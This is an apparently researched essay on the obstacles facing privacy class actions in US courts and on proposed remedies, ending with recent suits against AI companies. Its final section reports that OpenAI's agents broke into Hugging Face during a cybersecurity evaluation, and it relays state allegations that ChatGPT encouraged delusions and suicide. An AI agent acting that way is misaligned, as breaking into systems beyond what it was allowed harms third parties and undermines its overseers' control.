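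Cofone writes that the number of people affected by the same misconduct makes privacy harms "good candidates for class actions, but it is also their downfall". After a data breach, for example, only a minority of those affected suffer identity theft. Some courts have got around this by treating the increased risk of identity theft as the shared injury. Others have looked at the time and money that victims spend on protecting themselves. A few judges have treated a company's offer of free credit monitoring to everyone affected as an admission that everyone was harmed. Cofone thinks these approaches have limited use, partly because the Supreme Court has severely restricted them.

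Cofone proposes certifying the class on the loss of privacy itself, which he calls "opacity loss". A person loses opacity to a company as the company gets better at guessing what is true of them. Suppose one app user in ten sleeps less than five hours a night. Before the sale, the broker would have put the chance that Ana is one of them at 10%, but after reading three years of her logs, it puts the chance at 99%. For Ben, who used the app for a week, the estimate rises from 10% to 30%. Both lost some opacity through the same sale, even though only Ana lost a promotion over it. Cofone would let this shared loss unify the class where a tort or statute doesn't require proof of harm. If a federal statute does require it, he would rely on intangible privacy harm, which he thinks class members almost always share even if the later consequences differ.

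This would help most with commonality, the easier of Ana's two problems, but not with the consent box that some users ticked. Ben's loss is also much smaller than Ana's, although a court could create subclasses for payouts. Judges would also have to accept opacity loss as a harm, which is a bigger difficulty. The Ninth Circuit judges who compared Microsoft's tracking software to a store clerk would probably say that a company can learn a little more about someone without injuring them.

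Cofone also notes that when certification fails, the few people who pursue their claims alone will mostly end up in small claims courts, which don't set precedents. Arbitrators don't set precedents for the courts either. A company that litigates for favourable rules therefore has another reason to break up a class, since claims heard in small claims courts or arbitration can't produce an unfavourable precedent.

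### Uninjured class members after *Labcorp*

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court held that people without a concrete injury can't collect damages, but it didn't decide whether a court can certify a class that includes them. The Court took up that question in *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis* (*Labcorp*, 2025). Blind patients had sued Labcorp, a chain of medical laboratories, over touchscreen check-in kiosks that they couldn't use without help. California law provides at least $4,000 for each violation, and the potential damages came to as much as $500 million a year. Labcorp argued that the class included blind patients who preferred to talk to someone at the front desk and so had lost nothing.

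The Court dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering the question. *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards* (Howe, 2025) explains that the trial judge had approved two different definitions of the class, so it was unclear whether the appeal raised the question. Justice Kavanaugh alone dissented, writing in *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis* (2025) that injured and uninjured people can't share the same injury, so common questions can't predominate in a class that contains both.

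Covington's *Supreme Court Delays Resolution of Uninjured Class Member Debate* (2025) describes a three-way split among lower courts. Some refuse to certify any class with uninjured members. Others ask whether they can remove those members without a series of small trials. A more lenient group leaves the matter for later unless a "great many" members are uninjured. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda* records that the Supreme Court turned down another case on this question in March 2026, though the Chamber had urged it to take the case. Ana's chances therefore depend on where she sues. The Ninth Circuit is fairly lenient about uninjured class members, but it also dismissed the claim against Microsoft's tracking.

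### Four cents each: *Frank v. Gaos*

Cohen's fourth convention is "the rise of the cy pres settlement". In the best-known example, three users sued Google under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what online services may disclose. When someone clicked on a Google search result, the browser sent the destination website the address of the results page, which contained the search terms. A person who searched for a disease and clicked on a clinic's website thereby revealed that search to the clinic.

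In the settlement described in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Google Referrer Header Privacy Litigation* (2017), Google agreed to pay $8.5 million and to explain the practice on its website, but it could go on sending the search terms. In return, about 129 million people gave up their claims. About $3.2 million was for lawyers, administration and the three named plaintiffs. The remaining $5.3 million, which would have been about 4 cents each for the people who gave up claims, went to six organisations that promised to spend it on internet privacy, including AARP, the World Privacy Forum and research centres at Harvard and Stanford.

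Two class members, Theodore Frank and Melissa Holyoak, objected. Both were lawyers at the Center for Class Action Fairness, which challenges settlements of this kind. They argued that the parties could have held a lottery, or paid $5 to $10 to anyone who filed a claim, since few people would file. They pointed out that three of the six recipients were at universities where the plaintiffs' lawyers had studied. One of the three appeals judges thought this deserved a hearing, because those universities were to receive 47% of the money.

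The majority approved the settlement. In an earlier case against Facebook, the court had decided that $6.5 million was too little to distribute among 3.6 million people, about $1.80 each, so 4 cents was clearly too little. The judges reasoned that a claims process would pay only a tiny part of the class, while privacy programmes could indirectly benefit everyone. Mintz's *Court Approves Settlement Flash Cookie Class Action* (2011) adds a practical defence: a website may have only the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, of millions of visitors, and so no practical way to pay them. But the law firm also mentions a more cynical view, that a cy pres fund exists to justify the lawyers' fees. In the Google case the fee was $2.125 million, a quarter of the fund.

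The U.S. Supreme Court took *Frank v. Gaos* (2019) to decide whether a settlement that pays class members nothing can be "fair, reasonable, and adequate", as Rule 23 requires. It sent the case back without answering that question because no court had checked whether the named plaintiffs had standing after *Spokeo*. Only Justice Thomas addressed the question. Mann (2019), in *Justices sidestep decision on propriety of “cy pres” class-action settlements*, quotes his view that cy pres payments "are not a form of relief to the absent class members".

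After the trial judge found that the plaintiffs had standing, the parties negotiated a new settlement. Mealey's *Final OK Of $23 Million Settlement Sought In Lengthy Google Referrer Header* (2023) reports that it was worth $23 million and paid class members directly. In January 2024, readers of the website Top Class Actions (2023) reported receiving $7.70 each, in line with the objectors' guess of $5 to $10. These payments are awkward for the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, because two courts had considered the money impossible to distribute.

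But this worked only because hardly anyone filed a claim. At $7.70 each, $23 million could pay at most three million people, or a little over 2% of the original class, and the others still got nothing. Whether a few million payments of $7.70 are better than $5.3 million for privacy research is debatable. The payments at least go to people whose claims the settlement ended, and the lawyers don't choose the recipients.

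Cohen's word "rise" may also overstate how common these settlements are. Rubenstein (2018), in *Rubenstein Amicus Brief and Appendix*, told the Supreme Court that cases in which all the money goes to third parties are "remarkably rare". He had a reason to stress their rarity, because he was defending the Google settlement and wanted a narrow ruling. Even rare settlements can affect many people if each one covers 129 million.

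### Has the record improved?

Cohen called the record of privacy litigation "stunningly poor" in 2017. Duane Morris' *The Landscape Of Privacy Class Actions Continued To Shift* has since described thousands of claims over website tracking, many made through form letters or mass arbitration campaigns, which counts of court filings would miss. In 2025, lawyers filed fewer suits about biometrics and many more about tracking. This pattern is broadly consistent with Cohen's account.

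Settlements are a better test of Cohen's argument. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay $90 million to settle claims that it had used "Like" buttons on other websites to track users who had logged out. The plaintiffs overcame a standing challenge in the Ninth Circuit, and the settlement provided for payments to class members and required Meta to delete the data. That is a success by most standards, which counts against Cohen, but it took about ten years. Facebook had well over 100 million American users at the time of the tracking, so if most of them were in the class, the fund came to something like a dollar each before fees. Meta took in about $90 million every seven hours in 2022. It would be more informative to compare the settlement with what Facebook earned from tracking logged-out users, but only Meta could do that.

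T-Mobile's $350 million fund after a data breach was larger still. The trial judge awarded the lawyers $78.75 million of it, but an appeals court ruled in 2024 that this was too much. Other settlements offer something besides money. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) describes a tool that lets more than 169 million users keep their data out of advertising auctions. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the deal could be worth between $1.4 billion and $21.6 billion. Such a wide range suggests that nobody knows how many people will use the tool.

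"Stunningly poor" now looks too strong as a description of total settlement payments. It still describes fairly well what individuals receive, at least outside Illinois, where a biometric privacy law has produced much larger payments. It also describes what settlements contribute to the law, because they don't decide whether the company did anything wrong.

Defence lawyers, by contrast, think class actions punish companies too much. *Creative Pleadings*, a 2019 article from the law firm Wiley, objects that such suits could in effect require perfect cybersecurity. In his *Labcorp* dissent, Kavanaugh wrote that the threat of enormous damages can "coerce" companies into settling, and that consumers, workers and people with retirement accounts end up paying. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* reports that several justices also worried about a flood of suits during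 a recent argument over the Video Privacy Protection Act, which restricts disclosure of what people watch.

Some plaintiffs exploit the threat of a class action. Overlawyered's *Class action settlements* describes a plaintiff named Wuest who had filed ten other suits under California's privacy law. He had settled all of them privately before any court considered certifying a class, and the other members of the proposed classes got nothing. Judge William Alsup refused to let him represent a class, finding that he had used the threat of a class action "to extract an undeserved premium on an individual claim".

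It is hard to tell from the size of a settlement whether a company is paying too much. Ana's class claims $2 billion. Suppose the company expects a 50% chance of losing on standing, and a 10% chance each of losing on the waiver and on certification. The class then has a 0.5% chance of getting past all three, so its claim would be worth $10 million even if it were certain to win after that. An offer of $8 million is reasonable on those odds. Both sides can still complain, since the company is paying millions in a case it would almost certainly win and Ana's class is getting $4 a person when the statutory damages are $1,000. If a court struck down the waiver, the same claim would be worth $100 million, even though the sale of the logs was the same.

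## What would let courts deal with these harms, including harms from AI?

In her essay, Cohen asks how judicial process could adapt to harms that work through data and networks, and her criticisms of judges imply part of an answer. Ormerod, in *Privacy Qui Tam*, quotes her objection that terms of service demand very broad consent in advance, with users "effectively disclaiming any argument that mass data harvesting constitutes injury". Consent of this kind defeats Ana's claim outright, whereas an arbitration clause only moves it out of court. Facebook's lawyer made this argument in the litigation over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of users, telling the judge that people who consented to sharing their information could not be injured by it. The judge did not accept this at that stage, but other companies have won later in a case by relying on boilerplate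 consent.

Cohen thinks judges who dismiss suits on this basis are disengaging from the realities of modern commerce. She also objects to reasoning that would deny a class any money even when the misconduct affects the whole market and Congress has set one remedy for everyone. Judges could act on both points without new legislation by asking what Ana really agreed to when she tapped the button, and by treating a flat $1,000 per person as a reason to certify the class. But a trial judge can't overrule *Concepcion* or *TransUnion*, so Ana would still face an arbitration clause and a standing problem.

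### From courts to regulators

By 2021, Cohen was looking mostly outside the courts for an answer. In her paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she grants that lawsuits have some value because they make defendants account for what they did. But she finds public suits little better than private ones, because both respond only after harm has occurred, and the harm comes from the design of systems that many firms share.

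Public enforcers are also short of money. According to Ormerod, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy regulator, averages about ten privacy cases a year. It brought six in 2021, and three of those accused companies only of breaking their own privacy policies. Cohen thinks singling out a few bad actors tends to validate what everyone else is doing. Small targets also have no power to redesign the software they depend on. Many cases end in consent decrees, under which private auditors and the company's own staff do most of the checking. Cohen notes that even the FTC's record $5 billion fine against Facebook came to only a month's earnings. That is about right for revenue, but the fine was closer to three months of profit.

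Cohen proposes three remedies, and says reactions to them in Washington had ranged "from derision to embarrassed silence". One is to make large intermediaries police the smaller firms that depend on them. For example, an app store might have to reject any app that sends sleep logs to data brokers.

Another is disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of unlawful conduct. Suppose Ana's company made $20 million by selling the logs. An $8 million settlement would let it keep $12 million, whereas disgorgement would take all $20 million. Cohen's version wouldn't require anyone to trace an economic loss to a particular user. Even disgorgement deters only a company that expects to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the sale is still worth $15 million on average. Cohen would let regulators scale the payment to the size of the effects, which could fix this, but she leaves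 the formula to them.

Her last remedy is personal liability for senior executives and board members. It could reach wealth they gained from surveillance abuses even without proof that they knew of a specific violation.

All this would need legislation. The need became more pressing a month after the paper came out, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't recover money under a provision it had long used for that purpose.

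Cohen wants at least part of the disgorged profits to fund public oversight instead of "distributing a few dollars to each affected consumer". This is a little awkward because she lists cy pres settlements among the ways of disposing of privacy claims, and under her proposal Ana might again get nothing while the money went elsewhere. But the money would go to a public regulator rather than a university the lawyers had chosen, and the company would pay what it had earned, which may be far more than it would pay in a negotiated settlement.

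### Other ways around the obstacles

Cohen's plan depends on a well-funded and determined agency. Scholz, in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law*, argues that private suits keep enforcement going when money or political will runs out. They also uncover documents, and even a failed suit can show a regulator what to investigate. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, patients have no private right of action, and officials usually pursue cases involving groups of patients rather than individuals. Scholz thinks people whose cases officials don't pursue should be able to sue as a matter of dignity, regardless of any deterrent effect.

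To make the right usable, Scholz suggests larger awards and fee-shifting, under which a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's lawyers. A lawyer could then afford to take Ana's $1,000 claim as an individual case, so a refusal to certify the class would hurt her less. But fee-shifting wouldn't remove the injury requirement, and an arbitrator would still hear the claim if the company's terms required it. Scholz also supports basing relief on the defendant's gain rather than the plaintiff's loss, which would help Ana only once she was in court.

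Cohen's evidence that statutes with both public and private enforcement work better comes from comparing a few very different laws, so it is suggestive at most. Legislators clearly think it matters who can enforce a law. In 2021 the Florida House voted 118–1 for a privacy bill with a private right of action. The Senate removed that right under pressure from industry, the House rejected the change, and neither version became law.

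Ormerod's proposal avoids more of the obstacles. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. Such suits are centuries old, and one colonial law gave informers half of the fines for catching mackerel out of season. The best-known modern version is in the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government. After someone with evidence of fraud files a suit, the government has 60 days to decide whether to take it over. The person who filed receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the suit, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

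Under a privacy version, anyone could sue the sleep app company, even if they had never used the app. The claim would belong to the government, which never accepted the terms of service, and there would be no class to certify. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that a person suing under the False Claims Act could rely on the government's injury for standing. If the company had to give up $20 million and the reward was 25%, the person who sued would get $5 million and the government $15 million. Ana would get nothing unless she had brought the suit.

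California's Private Attorneys General Act shows how easily the drafting can go wrong. It lets workers sue over breaches of employment law only if they have suffered a breach themselves, and such workers have often signed arbitration clauses. In 2022 the US Supreme Court sent one worker's own claim to arbitration and dismissed the rest of her case. (California's highest court has since allowed workers in her position to pursue the rest in court.) Ormerod would therefore let anyone sue, injured or not, and give affected users no share of the penalty.

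The most serious objection is that Article II of the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law. Ormerod tries to answer it by letting the government take over a suit and drop it, but then an administration friendly to data companies could drop every case. As a fallback, he proposes that states pass similar laws. In 2022 he could still say that lower courts had unanimously rejected this objection to the False Claims Act, but two years later a federal judge in Florida held the act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional.

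Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, focuses more on what lawsuits do for the rest of the regulatory system. In a 2024 post on the blog Balkinization, she argues that liability can force information into the open when regulators get too close to companies, and that it lets courts give meaning to broad standards. She thinks the kind of court matters too. The EU's top court enforces a charter that protects personal data as a fundamental right, which gives weight to rules that might otherwise amount to paperwork. She complains that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, has no private right of action and leaves much of the substance to standards bodies.

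Europe still requires an injury, however. In 2023 the same court held that a breach of EU data protection law doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered some damage, although it needn't be serious. Ana's worry about where her logs had gone might be enough in Europe, but it would be a weak basis for a federal suit in the United States.

### The Illinois experiment

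The most serious test of private suits in American privacy law has been in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a mother could sue the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint, without having to prove any further harm.

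State courts aren't bound by Article III, although Ormerod notes that about half the states follow some version of the federal standing test. When Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, moved an Illinois suit to federal court, the plaintiffs themselves argued that they had alleged no concrete injury and that the case therefore belonged in state court. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, agreed with them in 2021.

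The written consent requirement also makes a class easier to certify, because a company usually either has the signed forms or doesn't. But the law doesn't stop companies from enforcing arbitration clauses, and Shutterfly and Snapchat both used theirs to get class actions out of court. Illinois can't easily change this after *Concepcion*.

The first jury verdict under the act came in October 2022, against the railway company BNSF. Truck drivers had scanned their fingerprints to enter its Illinois rail yards, and the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver. The judge awarded $5,000 for each violation, or $228 million in total. The following summer he threw out the award, because damages under the act are discretionary and BNSF was entitled to have a jury set them. The company then settled for $75 million, or roughly $1,600 a driver before legal fees, compared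 with $4 for each member of Ana's class.

Facebook had already paid $650 million to settle claims about its photo-tagging software, and about 1.6 million people received around $400 each. Later in 2021 it shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, though it cited wider concerns about the technology rather than the suit.

Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. The state didn't use it for more than a decade, then sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2022, after the Illinois settlement. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois, but the money went to the state, not to users. The sequence fits Scholz's view that private and public enforcement complement each other, although Texas might have sued anyway.

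The Illinois law went too far in one respect. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held, in a case against the burger chain White Castle, that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in by fingerprint 250 times a year could claim $250,000 a year even at the lower rate. White Castle estimated its possible liability at more than $17 billion, which is hard to defend as a penalty for how a company ran its time clock. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that, under an August 2024 amendment, repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation.

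In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that the amendment also covers cases that were pending when it passed. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick report in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* that the court reasoned that the amendment governs damages, not liability, and that Illinois law applies such changes to existing cases. According to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*, a person can now recover at most $1,000 for negligence and $5,000 for an intentional violation. The BNSF award would have been the same under this rule because the jury counted only one violation per driver.

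Companies may be able to push damages lower still. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) points out that the ruling reinforces the argument that damages are discretionary, which undid the BNSF award. But the ruling could also help some plaintiffs. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* notes that courts may have to reconsider whether these suits belong in federal court, where a class action under state law generally needs more than $5 million at stake. At $1,000 a person, that means more than 5,000 people, so smaller classes might return to state court, where they don't have to meet the federal injury requirement.

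### Three kinds of AI suit

The abstract of Cohen's 2017 essay doesn't mention AI, and the essay came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so applying her four conventions to AI is an inference. In her 2021 paper, she asks what it means to withdraw consent after a company has used someone's data to train a model. The FTC had given one answer two months earlier, in a settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built with users' photos.

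Suits over data and biometrics are closest to Cohen's subject. Clearview copied billions of photos from the web to build a search engine for faces, which it sells mainly to police. The people in the photos had no contract with Clearview, so waivers weren't much of a problem, and plaintiffs could get around standing requirements by suing in state court. The main difficulty was the settlement, because the company couldn't afford to pay so many people a meaningful amount.

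In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the company's estimated value of $225 million. If 20 million people shared it, each would get about $2.60 before legal fees. They would get money only after an event such as a sale or stock market listing, or if the class took a share of revenue instead. More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement didn't require Clearview to change its practices. People who sued Clearview now benefit if it grows, which is nearly the opposite of disgorgement.

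Suits over deaths linked to chatbots avoid most of the four obstacles. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. A death is a concrete injury, and the claim is large enough to bring without a class action. Waivers can still be an obstacle. Another mother told a Senate committee in 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration and limit its liability to $100, based on terms her son had accepted at 15.

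The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court. OpenAI disputed that it was to blame. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The main issues in such cases are causation, whether a chatbot is a product, and whether its output is protected speech.

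In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. In January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the case, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. Galanter would expect a repeat player to settle a case like this one, but almost any company would want to avoid a jury trial against a bereaved mother.

These deaths are much more like a car crash than like Ana's insurance premium. But if a chatbot company sold its users' private conversations and nobody could identify a consequence, the users would probably face all four obstacles.

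State governments can avoid nearly all of them. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

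A state hasn't agreed to ChatGPT's terms of service and doesn't need to certify a class. If it sues in its own courts under its own consumer law, it generally doesn't have to show that a particular user suffered a concrete injury either. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over an incident that an ordinary user couldn't easily have sued over. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The state alleges that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).

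Cohen worried that public enforcers pick marginal targets, but these states have chosen one of the largest AI companies. Her other worry, that a rich defendant will pay and continue as before, still applies unless the states obtain changes to the product. Penalties in such cases often go to the state, so families who want compensation may still have to bring their own suits, of which OpenAI already faces more than a dozen.
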